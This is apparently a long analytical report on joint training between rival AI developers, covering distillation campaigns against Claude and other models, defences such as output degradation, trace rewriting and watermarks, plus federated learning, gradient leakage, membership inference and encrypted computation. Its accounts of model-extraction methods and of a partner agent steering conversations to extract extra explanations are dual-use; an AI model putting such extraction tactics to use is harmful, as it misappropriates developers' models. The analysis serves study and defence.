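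Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, gave a broadly similar account in a joint cybersecurity advisory the same month. They named six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and concluded that distillation was the core of those companies' development strategy. They listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as targets.

All of this evidence comes from the accused companies' competitors or from the US government. Anthropic based its February attributions on matching internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but outsiders cannot check most of that. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that critics call Anthropic hypocritical, because AI developers themselves train on copyrighted material, and suspect that it wants tighter regulation of Chinese rivals. Neither criticism casts much doubt on the volume of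 traffic, which Anthropic could measure directly. It is less certain how much the traffic improved the rival models. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

Developers now plan for the threat of copying through outputs, and this matters most for joint training. Anthropic banned accounts and added defences throughout the year, yet the campaigns it disclosed in September were far larger than those in February. Better detection may account for part of the difference. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was already pessimistic in July, after Anthropic first accused Alibaba.

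### How a joint run compares

The illustrative run in the previous section passes 2.56 billion tokens of each company's output to the other over 512,000 rollouts. If each agent sends ten messages per rollout, each company collects 5.12 million messages from the other. That is more than the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot AI in February, but about a thirtieth of Alibaba's total. At its peak rate, Alibaba would have collected that many exchanges in less than two days.

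Counting messages exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it ignores what the messages contain. Most of the campaigns in the September report sought full reasoning, using prompts the copier chose. Agents in a joint run can keep their reasoning private, and many of their messages would be short notes such as "the lookup function returns a dictionary". The companies could also have the task server grade the finished code without showing it to either partner. If that cut the shared text from 5,000 tokens per rollout to 500, each company would receive 256 million tokens, mostly about dividing up work.

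But the text would cover valuable skills. The accused companies most wanted agentic work, tool use and coding, and two developers would choose the same subjects for a joint run because their agents interact in that work. The partner's agent also writes half of every conversation, so it could keep asking for explanations that the task doesn't require. If those explanations don't lower the score, training would not discourage the other agent from giving them.

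A rival can already buy text similar to what a joint run would give it. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, 2.56 billion tokens cost $64,000, a small sum for a frontier developer. A joint run therefore gives a determined copier little that it couldn't get elsewhere, at least when the agents run on released models. Its main effect is to remove the risk of being detected and losing an account, since the partner is entitled to the text. If the run uses unreleased models, it also gives the partner an early look at them.

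### What the defences would do to training

Developers look for distillation in patterns across many requests. *DistillGuard* describes a single distillation query as indistinguishable from a legitimate one, but Anthropic can often recognise a campaign by its volume, repetitive structure and focus on skills that are valuable for training. A joint run has the same features because it repeats each task several times and all its tasks exercise a few skills. Anthropic would have to exempt its partner from automatic blocking, and would then struggle to use its detectors to distinguish permitted training from copying.

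Rate limits would slow the run. With a cap of 10,000 rollouts a day, the illustrative run would take 51 days. The companies could raise the cap for each other, as with the detectors, but they would lose the protection it provides.

Altering the text is a more troubling defence for a joint run. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to make subtle changes to their models' replies when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less. In a joint run, the partner's agent would be learning from those replies. If the seller agent's developer became suspicious mid-run and began degrading its agent's messages, the buyer agent might learn to ignore them. The buyer agent's developer would see only that the pair's scores had fallen, which also happens when training becomes unstable.

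*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler version, in which a language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning so that it stays coherent and reaches the same correct answer but is much less useful for training. A simple instruction to rewrite worked well, and the teacher's performance stayed the same or improved. A company could put such a rewriter between its agent and its partner. However, the rewriter might remove an explanation that the partner needs. The agents would also settle on conventions that suit the rewritten messages, and those conventions might fail with customers unless the rewriter stayed in place after release.

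Hiding a model's reasoning interferes less with joint training, because developers can update their own models separately without sharing it. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, which makes the saved text less useful to anyone trying to copy the model. Identity checks would not interfere with joint training, because the partners already know each other.

Watermarks could help a company find out afterwards whether its partner had copied its model. A watermark is a pattern in a teacher model's text that a student model picks up in training and that the teacher's owner can later test for. Ma and colleagues report almost no false alarms with theirs. But a copier can remove many watermarks by paraphrasing the text before training. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the signal in how the model interacts with people instead of in its word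 choice. The student picks up this habit, and the owner can check for it by questioning the suspected copy.

This approach might suit a joint run if the habit were irrelevant to the task. An honest partner would not train on the marked text, so its agent would be unlikely to pick up the habit. A useful habit would be a poor choice because an honest partner's agent might learn it from the task's rewards alone.

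The evidence for all these defences is still thin. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* points out that existing tests assume a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on the unprocessed replies. The paper measures an attacker's resources by the number of different prompts and the total number of queries. A partner in the illustrative run would be allowed up to 64,000 prompts and 512,000 queries, so a defence that worked in the existing tests might well fail in that run.

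### Contracts and trade secrets

Developers forbid rivals from training on their outputs. Under the terms in force in 2025, OpenAI's customers could not use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial customers could not use its services to build "a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google barred users of its Gemini API from using it "to develop models that compete with the Services". In 2026, Anthropic and the three US agencies described the distillation campaigns as breaches of such terms.

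These clauses are broad enough that they might prohibit even the frozen-partner design, because the replies from the rival's model would help determine which of the agent's words earned a reward. A lawyer could argue that the agent is using the service in an ordinary way, much as a customer does when negotiating, but a cautious developer would ask for permission.

Two companies that both want a joint run could easily replace their standard terms with a contract that lets each company train on its own agents' tokens and forbids any other use of the shared text. Enforcing the contract is harder because each company trains on its own machines, where the other cannot see which data was used. A watermark might provide evidence of copying, but only after the copy existed.

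Trade-secret law protects model weights more clearly than model outputs. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights that a company keeps secret fit this description well, but the replies it sells to millions of people do not, at least individually. The Act also expressly permits reverse engineering.

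Copying on a large scale may be different. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that collecting them this way could still be theft of the underlying database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could make a similar argument about distillation through fraudulent accounts, but the argument would be much weaker against a partner it had invited to receive the text.

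Methods are harder to contain than weights or text. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier work on weights to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, and lists 44 ways these could leak. Some require only a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Engineers from two companies on a joint project would have many such conversations, because they would have to agree on rewards and work out why scores had dropped. An engineer who learns a rival's trick cannot forget it, and the rival might later sue over an idea that the engineer's company had developed independently. Limiting meetings to a few staff who work on nothing else would reduce the risk, but it would keep what they learned from the people who build the models.

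### Export rules

If the companies are in different countries, the project may also need a government's approval. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that controls China proposed in October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models and agents. The controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreign users reach the model through an API, so they would treat the possible project designs very differently.

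Two agents that only exchange messages through such an interface would therefore seem to fall outside the controls, even though the messages could help a foreign rival train. Moving a restricted Chinese model to a foreign host would count as an export. The commerce ministry would automatically license low-risk cases, such as deployment in the company's own overseas cloud, Yicai reports, but a competitor's data centre is unlikely to qualify. The ministry also plans automatic licences for joint research that uses overseas resources, according to its answers on 凤凰网, and these might cover a joint training run. Companies must already register before exporting any technology on the list.

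The draft would ban some exports outright. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) gives as examples core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and agents built for national defence. Other technology would need an export licence above certain thresholds. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) sets these out for models: at least two trillion parameters, at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or a place among the world's top ten. Technology that its developer has already made public would be exempt, so the draft would mainly affect closed models such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

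Agent technology has its own thresholds. The coordination threshold applies to systems in which at least 60 agents work together at once, agree at least 85% of the time and take no more than twice as long as a single agent. A run with two agents would be well below it. But a single agent would meet another threshold if it could reliably plan and complete chains of 20 or more subtasks, and many useful partners for a joint run would need that ability. The companies could still exchange messages, but the Chinese partner might need a licence to explain how its agent plans.

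Running a joint project from a third country may not prevent a developer's home government from intervening. The agent company Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

US rules have been less stable. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it announced that May that it was withdrawing them, before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade-promotion centre. Two weeks later, the same bulletin reported that the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models.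 Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China in any case. By October the Chinese government was publicly objecting to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). An American and a Chinese developer would struggle to plan months of shared training when either government could change the rules partway through.

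## Federated learning between competitors

Ten pharmaceutical companies trained a model together between 2019 and 2022, even though they guard their experimental data much as AI developers guard their weights. They used federated learning, which trains a shared model from updates that each participant computes on data it keeps to itself. The technique is an obvious candidate for joint training between AI developers, but its inventors designed it to hide data, and a company that builds agents has at least as much reason to hide its model.

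### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the technique at Google for mobile phones. What people type could improve a phone's text prediction, but it is private and there is a great deal of it. McMahan and colleagues therefore left the data on the phones and sent the model there to train. One round of the standard algorithm, federated averaging, has four steps:

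1. A server sends every participant the current weights, w.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data for a while. Participant k ends up with weights wₖ.
3. Each participant sends wₖ, or just the change wₖ − w, back to the server.
4. The server averages the results, and the average becomes the starting point for the next round.

If participant k has nₖ training examples and all the participants together have n, the average is

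w(new) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Suppose company A has 300 examples, company B has 100, and the model has a single weight, currently 1.0. A's training moves it to 1.4 and B's moves it to 0.6. The new weight is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.2, and both companies start the next round from there. The same calculation applies to every weight in a real model.

If the participants averaged their models after every training step, they would spend most of their time communicating. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication when they let each participant train for longer between averages.

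### A poor fit for rival agents

Averaging two models' weights makes sense only if each weight does the same job in both. Rival developers' models differ in the number and width of their layers, so many weights in one have no counterpart in the other. Even if two models have the same design, their internal features tend to be arranged differently if they started from different random weights, and their average is usually worse than either model. Federated averaging avoids this problem by starting every participant from the same weights. Two developers would therefore have to start over from a shared model, or one would have to give its model to the other.

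The algorithm also doesn't keep the model secret, since every participant receives all of its weights in every round. Both companies therefore finish with the same agent. That would solve much of the coordination problem, because their customers would be using copies of one agent, but the companies would have little to compete on except price and the software around the model.

Federated averaging also does not train rival agents against each other. In the driving game from the first section, each company would train privately against copies of its own agent. Suppose a positive weight means "keep left" and a negative one means "keep right". If A's training ends at +1 and B's at −1, the average is 0, and the new agent picks a side at random. Later rounds would probably break the tie, because both companies start each round from the same weights, and any small preference for one side would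 move both in that direction. But this agreement would come from sharing a model, so it would not extend to a company that stayed outside.

When two companies update separate models on shared rollouts, they have nothing to average. Federated learning is useful only if they want part of their systems to be the same.

### Variants that need less in common

Researchers have loosened the standard algorithm in several ways, some of which allow different models and some of which only reduce communication.

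| Variant | What participants exchange | What they must have in common | What each one gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapters | Changes to a small add-on | The base model | The same add-on |
| Exchanged predictions | Answers to agreed prompts, often with probabilities | The prompts | An improved version of its own model |
| Federated reinforcement learning | Weights or gradients of a policy | The policy's architecture | The same policy |
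| Infrequent synchronisation | Changes to all the weights, at long intervals | The whole architecture | The same model |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a frozen model behaves. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, a layer with weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. At a typical rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have 131,072 weights, 1/128 as many as the layer.

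Averaging the B and A parts of adapters separately can give the wrong result. If one company's B and A are the single numbers 2 and 1, and the other's are 1 and 3, their products are 2 and 3, which average 2.5. Averaging the parts first gives 1.5 × 2 = 3. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, demonstrated a method that combines adapters at full rank, which should avoid this error, and reports results comparable to training on pooled data. The model had only 35 million parameters and predicted where proteins bind other molecules.

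Adapters would let developers share only a small part of a model, but an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Rivals would need a common base, most likely an open-weight model, so their own frontier models would not benefit directly.

Exchanging predictions removes that restriction. The participants agree on a set of prompts, and each runs its own model on them and trains it towards the average answer. If A's model gives a 0.9 probability that a buyer will accept an offer and B's gives 0.5, both train towards 0.7. Hanser and colleagues built a federated system for drug discovery on this principle in 2025. Apheris, a German company that sells federated-learning software, lists it among several systems in its account of the field.

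For language models, the nearest evidence is HACPO, the method of pooling solo rollouts, which worked with different architectures at around three to four billion parameters. But companies that exchange predictions are agreeing to let each other distill their models, so each would hand over the same material that developers now ban accounts for collecting.

Federated reinforcement learning trains a shared policy by averaging updates from several participants. Each participant runs the policy in its own environment, calculates how to change the weights to earn more reward, and sends in the change. Researchers have mostly tested it with small networks on games and simulated control tasks. It suits warehouse operators who want one robot controller without revealing their floor plans. Two developers with separate agents have no shared policy to improve, and the method doesn't put their agents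 in the same rollout.

### Training across slow connections

Frequent synchronisation is impractical between distant data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives an example in which a training step takes 4 seconds and synchronising over the internet takes 60. If the sites synchronise after every step, their processors do useful work 6.25% of the time. Synchronising after every 500 steps raises the figure to 97%, but copies of a model that train separately for that long tend to drift apart, and naive averaging then damages the merged model.

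DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, reduces the damage with two optimisers. (An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights.) Each of K sites takes many ordinary steps with the inner optimiser, moving its weights from w to wₖ. The sites then calculate the average movement,

Δ = (1/K) × Σₖ (wₖ − w)

and the outer optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights. If it simply added Δ, this would be federated averaging with equal shares. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which steadies the path.

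According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), researchers have used DiLoCo and its extensions to train models of up to 10 billion parameters with up to 500 times less communication. With up to eight copies of the model, DiLoCo matched ordinary training on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Most of this research used only such measures and did not test how well the models performed tasks after further training, which matters more for agents.

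Later versions mostly reduce waiting. *NoLoCo* (2025), from the company Gensyn, drops the step in which all sites synchronise at once, and reports up to 4% lower perplexity than DiLoCo and up to four times faster training. DiLoCo can become unstable when a synchronisation fails, so *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronisation with partial mixing that keeps the model copies similar. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is also meant to make training withstand faults. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval between synchronisations during training, and communicates 27% less often than DiLoCo in initial training and 24.6% less often in fine-tuning.

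These methods weaken one practical objection to joint training, that rivals would need a fast link between their data centres. They don't improve secrecy, because every site still holds a full copy of the model. A single company with several data centres can use them easily, but two rivals would first have to agree to own one model together.

### How an update gives away data

Participants in federated learning never send their data, but the updates they send depend on it. Take a very simple model that predicts whether a buyer will accept an offer by adding up one weight for each word in the seller's message. Write the message as a list x, with 1 for each word that appears and 0 for each word that doesn't. With the usual squared error, the gradient is

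gradient = (prediction − outcome) × x

Suppose the words are "discount", "urgent" and "warranty", and the message contains only the first two, so x = (1, 1, 0). If the model predicted 0.2 and the buyer accepted (an outcome of 1), the gradient is (−0.8, −0.8, 0). Anyone who receives this gradient can tell that the message contained "discount" and "urgent" but not "warranty".

Something similar happens in many language models, which begin with a table that has one row of numbers for each token. The gradient is zero in the row of every token missing from the input, so the nonzero rows reveal which tokens were present. Large batches and many local steps obscure this information, because the update then mixes thousands of texts, but they don't remove it.

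The best evidence on leakage between competitors comes from the drug companies' project, MELLODDY. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. In this test, each record was a chemical compound. A competitor that learned which compounds a company was studying might guess its strategy. Against a single company's update, the attack was right more than 90% of the time.

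The companies considered differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to updates to mathematically limit what the updates reveal, but it made the model too inaccurate. They used secure aggregation instead.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server add up participants' updates without having access to any individual one. Each pair of participants secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server adds the updates.

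Suppose companies A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and −1, which sum to 6. A and B share the mask 7, A and C share −3, and B and C share 10.

| Company | True update | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 7 + (−3) | 9 |
| B | 2 | − 7 + 10 | 5 |
| C | −1 | − (−3) − 10 | −8 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server receives 9, 5 and −8, which add up to the correct total, 6. Each number looks random by itself if the masks are drawn from a large enough range. A can then subtract its own update, 5, from the total to learn that the other two companies' updates sum to 1, but it doesn't learn how much of that came from B.

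If A and B are the only participants and their updates are 5 and 2, the sum is 7. A can subtract its own 5 to get B's exact update. Better masks can't prevent this, because they hide only what each company sends, and A works out B's update from the total, which both companies receive. Over a whole run, A would get all of B's updates, and each would be as open to attack as an unmasked one. The masks would still hide the updates from the server, but two rivals are far more likely to worry about each other.

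A third participant helps only if it is independent. If C passes its updates to A, A can again recover B's. An attacker may also be able to trace information to a company by comparing the total before and after that company leaves, so the MELLODDY partners looked to rules under which companies could join or leave only in groups. Larger groups make it harder to attribute information to any one company. In a group of ten, a company could still discover that somebody had trained on a certain compound, but it couldn't tell which of the other nine had.

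Keeping individual updates secret also makes governance harder, because nobody can easily tell who contributed most or who sent a harmful update. Oldenhof and colleagues call private scoring of contributions a largely unexplored problem.

### MELLODDY

MELLODDY ran for three years with support from the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the drug industry. Its ten companies included AstraZeneca, Bayer, Novartis and Amgen. *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's results paper, reports that the combined data included more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million small molecules. Each company wanted to predict how molecules would behave in its own laboratory tests, and treated both the molecules and the tests as trade secrets.

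The design split the model in two. A common "trunk" turned a molecule's chemical description x into a list of useful features, and each company's private "head" turned those features into predictions for its own tests:

features = σ(W₀ x)

predictions of company k = Wₖ × features

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. All ten companies trained W₀ together through secure aggregation. Company k updated Wₖ alone and never sent it anywhere. The network had a single hidden layer, so it was tiny compared with a language model.

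The partners put as much work into governance as into cryptography. Each company kept its data in its own cloud account and prepared it according to a common manual. Owkin, a French AI company, ran the central server, and an extra mask known only to the drug companies hid even the total from it. An outside firm audited the platform, security experts at each drug company reviewed the findings, and every partner signed off. After that, at least three of the companies had to review any change to the code. Computing for the third year's runs cost about $1.2 million.

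All ten companies got slightly better models. Oldenhof and colleagues measured gains as a share of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. The typical gain was 4% for sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% for estimating how active they were. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the companies' starting scores for the sorting task as 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1. A starting score of 0.7 would therefore have risen to about 0.712. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew more, by about 10%.

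The benefits were also uneven. Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, quotes Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, who recalls that companies that contributed a lot of data got little back, while small contributors got more. A leading AI developer would expect the same result from a joint training run with a weaker one.

### OpenFold3 and other consortia

A more recent project had much larger gains. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda used federated learning to fine-tune OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the joint shape of a protein and a molecule bound to it. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that they trained it on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. The share of high-quality predictions of the contact surface rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share of correct placements of the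 bound molecule rose from 28.9% to 46.8%.

Apheris ran the project and sells the software, so it has an interest in these numbers, but some details strengthen them. DeepTech's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026) describes a control model that started from the same version of OpenFold3 and trained only on recent public data. The control did clearly worse than the federated model, so the private structures account for at least part of the gain. The federated model also beat every model that a single company had fine-tuned on its own data. Attempts to extract the training data found no usable leak. The partners had not yet tested the model on public benchmarks or against the newest competitors.

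Apheris's *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the logistics. The five companies used 80 Nvidia H100 processors, 16 each, for about a month. They averaged their weights after every ten optimiser steps, so each round had to wait for the slowest company. In Apheris's example, a company that takes 24 seconds longer than the others per round delays everyone by 40 minutes over 100 rounds. All the companies had to complete their security approvals and reserve processors for the same month.

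The contracts separate what each company brought from what the group made, and the members own the resulting model's weights, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the training would improve the public version of OpenFold3, but a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* mentions no plans to release the model outside the consortium. Four companies, three of them from the first project, have since begun training a shared model that predicts how tightly molecules bind.

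Other consortia establish trust differently. In FAITE, a pilot in which five companies train models on data about biological drugs such as antibodies, the law firm Faegre Drinker acts as the neutral broker. Its *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026) describes how the firm collected information from each company and produced anonymised analyses for the group. Eli Lilly's TuneLab is an exchange between unequal partners, in which Lilly lets smaller companies use its models and they let Lilly train those models on their data. Amsen reports that TuneLab had accepted about 50 of more than 600 applicants by April 2026.

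### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers could organise joint training in much the same way, by hiring a neutral operator, commissioning an audit, agreeing on data formats and reserving computing time together. The size of the updates would make this harder, but perhaps not impossible. Apheris puts one company's update at about 2 gigabytes, while an update to a model with two trillion one-byte weights would be a thousand times larger. Methods like DiLoCo are designed to make such exchanges infrequent.

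The drug companies' commercial position is much harder for AI developers to reproduce. Drug companies sell drugs, and a better prediction model helps all of them find molecules they then patent separately. They could start from OpenFold3 because none of them depended on keeping such a model to itself. A frontier AI developer sells access to its model, so a jointly owned model would compete with its main product.

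MELLODDY's security also relied on the assumption that partners would be curious but not destructive, because a company that corrupted the shared trunk would damage its own predictions as well. Two AI developers with separate agents lack that protection, since one could send harmful updates to a shared component and then quietly leave that component out of its own product.

Adding updates together conceals each company's contribution when five or ten take part, but when there are only two, each can subtract its own update from the total to recover the other's. To share a component without exposing their updates to each other, two developers would need multi-party computation that keeps even the total hidden, or trusted hardware that does the averaging where neither can see it.

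A consortium of developers could still use federated learning to train something less valuable than their flagship models, such as a shared practice partner for their agents. They would start from an open-weight model and fine-tune an adapter on private records of their agents' encounters, using secure aggregation to hide each developer's contribution. Each developer would then privately train its own agent against the partner. If the partner always kept left, the agents would learn to keep left too, and would probably cooperate better with each other. This would not be joint training, though, and the agents could learn from the partner only the conventions that its small adapter had learned.

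## Encrypted computation and secure hardware

Multi-party computation can hide even the total that secure aggregation reveals, because the developers keep computing on that total in a form neither can read and reveal only a result they have agreed to share. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and trusted hardware prevents a computer's operator from reading what runs on it. In principle, developers could use any of these methods for an entire joint training run without showing each other their models.

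### Adding and multiplying secrets

Multi-party computation usually starts with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts. Suppose company A has the number x = 5, company B has y = 3, and they keep only the last two digits of every result, so 105 counts as 5. A keeps a random share, 62, and sends B 43, because 62 + 43 = 105. B keeps 22 and sends A 81, because 22 + 81 = 103. B learns nothing about x from the 43, since for any x there is a share A could have kept that gives x when added to 43.

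To add the two numbers, each company adds the shares it holds. A gets 62 + 81 = 143, which counts as 43, and B gets 43 + 22 = 65. These are shares of the right answer, because 43 + 65 = 108, which counts as 8. The companies don't need to exchange messages to do the addition, and they can use the new shares in the next calculation without revealing the 8.

Multiplication is harder:

x × y = (62 + 43) × (81 + 22) = 62×81 + 62×22 + 43×81 + 43×22

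A can calculate 62×81 and B can calculate 43×22, but the other two products each need one share from A and one from B. If A sent 62 to B, B could work out x.

The standard solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. A trusted dealer or a separate protocol prepares the triple in advance and gives each company a share of all three numbers. The companies then reveal x − a and y − b, which look random because a and b are random, and use the identity

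xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

| Quantity | A's share | B's share | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 62 | 43 | 5 |
| y | 81 | 22 | 3 |
| a | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| b | 64 | 26 | 90 |
| c = ab | 71 | 59 | 30 |
| x − a | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| y − b | 17 | 96 | 13 |
| xy | 93 | 22 | 15 |

The companies send each other only their shares of x − a and y − b. A then calculates 71 + 58×64 + 13×12 + 58×13 = 4,693, and B calculates 59 + 58×26 + 13×35 = 2,022. The last two digits of these results, 93 and 22, are shares of 15. Each triple can be used only once, because using the same a for two secrets would reveal the difference between them.

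### Why this is slow for a language model

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the companies can handle all the multiplications in one table with a single exchange. The steps in between, such as softmax, are harder. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by finding the largest score, taking exponentials and dividing, and each of these operations needs its own protocol and further exchanges. Each layer also has to wait for the one before it.

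Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, describe a system that speeds up these steps. To project its running time over a network, they use the formula

time = computing time + 2 × data / bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time

where "data" is what each party sends and a round is one exchange that the next step has to wait for. They tested BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on a text of 128 tokens. Each party sent 0.89 gigabytes, and the calculation took 1.1 seconds with one GPU per party. They project 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower one with a round trip of 4 milliseconds.

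Those projections imply about 1,100 rounds. If two companies' data centres were 60 milliseconds apart, the rounds alone would take over a minute, however fast the processors were.

### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, the owner of some data encrypts it and sends it to a server, which adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the owner can decrypt. The two sides exchange messages only at the start and the end, avoiding the many rounds of communication in multi-party computation, but multiplying encrypted numbers is slow.

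A toy scheme for single bits shows why. Let the secret key be 101. To encrypt a 1, the owner takes a small odd number and adds a multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 7 + 7×101 = 714, and another is 5 + 4×101 = 409. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). The product 714 × 409 leaves a remainder of 7 × 5 = 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1. Multiplying by 409 again should also give 1. But 35 × 5 = 175 is larger than the key, so the remainder is 175 − 101 = 74, which is even, and the product decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

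The small odd numbers are noise, which makes the encryption secure but grows with every multiplication. Real schemes use far larger numbers, but they also allow only a limited number of multiplications before the data needs refreshing. This refreshing, called bootstrapping, doesn't require decryption, but it is slow. These schemes also can't calculate softmax directly, so developers approximate it with sums and products, which uses up more multiplications.

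### Measured costs

Most of the best recent measurements use eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, far smaller than frontier models. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) spread homomorphic encryption over several GPUs, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automated the division of work. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) adapted homomorphic encryption to generating text one token at a time. For training, *Felid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a very small model on encrypted text.

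| Source | Method | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Li and Schmid | Multi-party computation | Llama-3.1-8B reads 64 tokens | 10.6 s on two GPUs, after preparing 160 GB of single-use random data |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 241 s on one Nvidia B200 GPU, 43 s on eight |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 94.5 s on one Nvidia H100 GPU, 21.6 s on eight RTX PRO 6000s |
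| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B writes one token | Under 100 s on a GPU |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Fine-tuning a two-layer model, 16 texts per batch | 650 s |

Jayashankar and colleagues report that, without encryption, Llama-3-8B processes 128 tokens in 0.02 seconds on one B200 and 0.03 seconds on one H100. Their encrypted system is therefore about 12,000 times slower than unencrypted computation on the same chip, and the system in *TurboFHE* is about 3,000 times slower. At 100 seconds per token, an agent would need almost 14 hours to write a 500-token message.

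Multi-party computation looks better, with a slowdown of several hundred times, but that test hid only the prompt. The model's weights were public, and hiding them as well would add to the overhead. The method also needs 2.5 gigabytes of random data per token. At that rate, the 2.56 billion tokens that each company sends in the illustrative run would need more than six billion gigabytes.

Encrypted inference has become faster quickly. Running BERT-base under homomorphic encryption on one A100 GPU took 602 seconds with THOR (2025), 66 seconds with Cerium and 24.6 seconds with TurboFHE. For multi-party computation, *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 200 and 832 seconds for two 2023 systems running a seven-billion-parameter Llama. Another 24-fold speedup would still leave encrypted inference with Llama-3-8B more than 100 times slower than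 ordinary inference. Much of the recent gain also came from better software, which can't improve indefinitely.

Encrypted training is further behind. The model in *Felid* has two layers, compared with 32 in Llama-3-8B. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also kept the original weights fixed, trained only small adapters, and replaced softmax with a function that is easier to encrypt. Their method was still eight times as fast as the previous best. An older system, POSEIDON, trains whole networks under a key that the participants hold jointly, but *HE-OFT* (2026) notes that POSEIDON's overhead grows with the size of the network. *HE-OFT* avoids that overhead by having each participant train on unencrypted data and encrypting only the aggregation. This does not help rivals whose agents have separate weights.

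Most of these systems also assume that one side owns the model and the other owns the data, which doesn't fit a joint run. Company A could run its agent on B's encrypted messages without being able to read them, but the replies, and any update A calculated from them, would be encrypted under B's key. A would have to ask B to decrypt the update to its own agent. A jointly held key would solve this but require more communication between the companies.

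### Protected processors

A trusted execution environment uses hardware to isolate a program, so that the machine's operator can run it but can't read or alter it. The processor works on unencrypted numbers inside the isolated area and encrypts them when they leave, so the arithmetic is almost as fast as usual.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how confidential computing works on a machine with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) places a whole virtual machine in encrypted memory and withholds the keys from the operator's software. Nvidia's GPUs extend the protected area and encrypt their traffic with the processor and one another.

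An outsider also needs evidence that the machine is running the right program, which remote attestation provides. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for software it has already reviewed.

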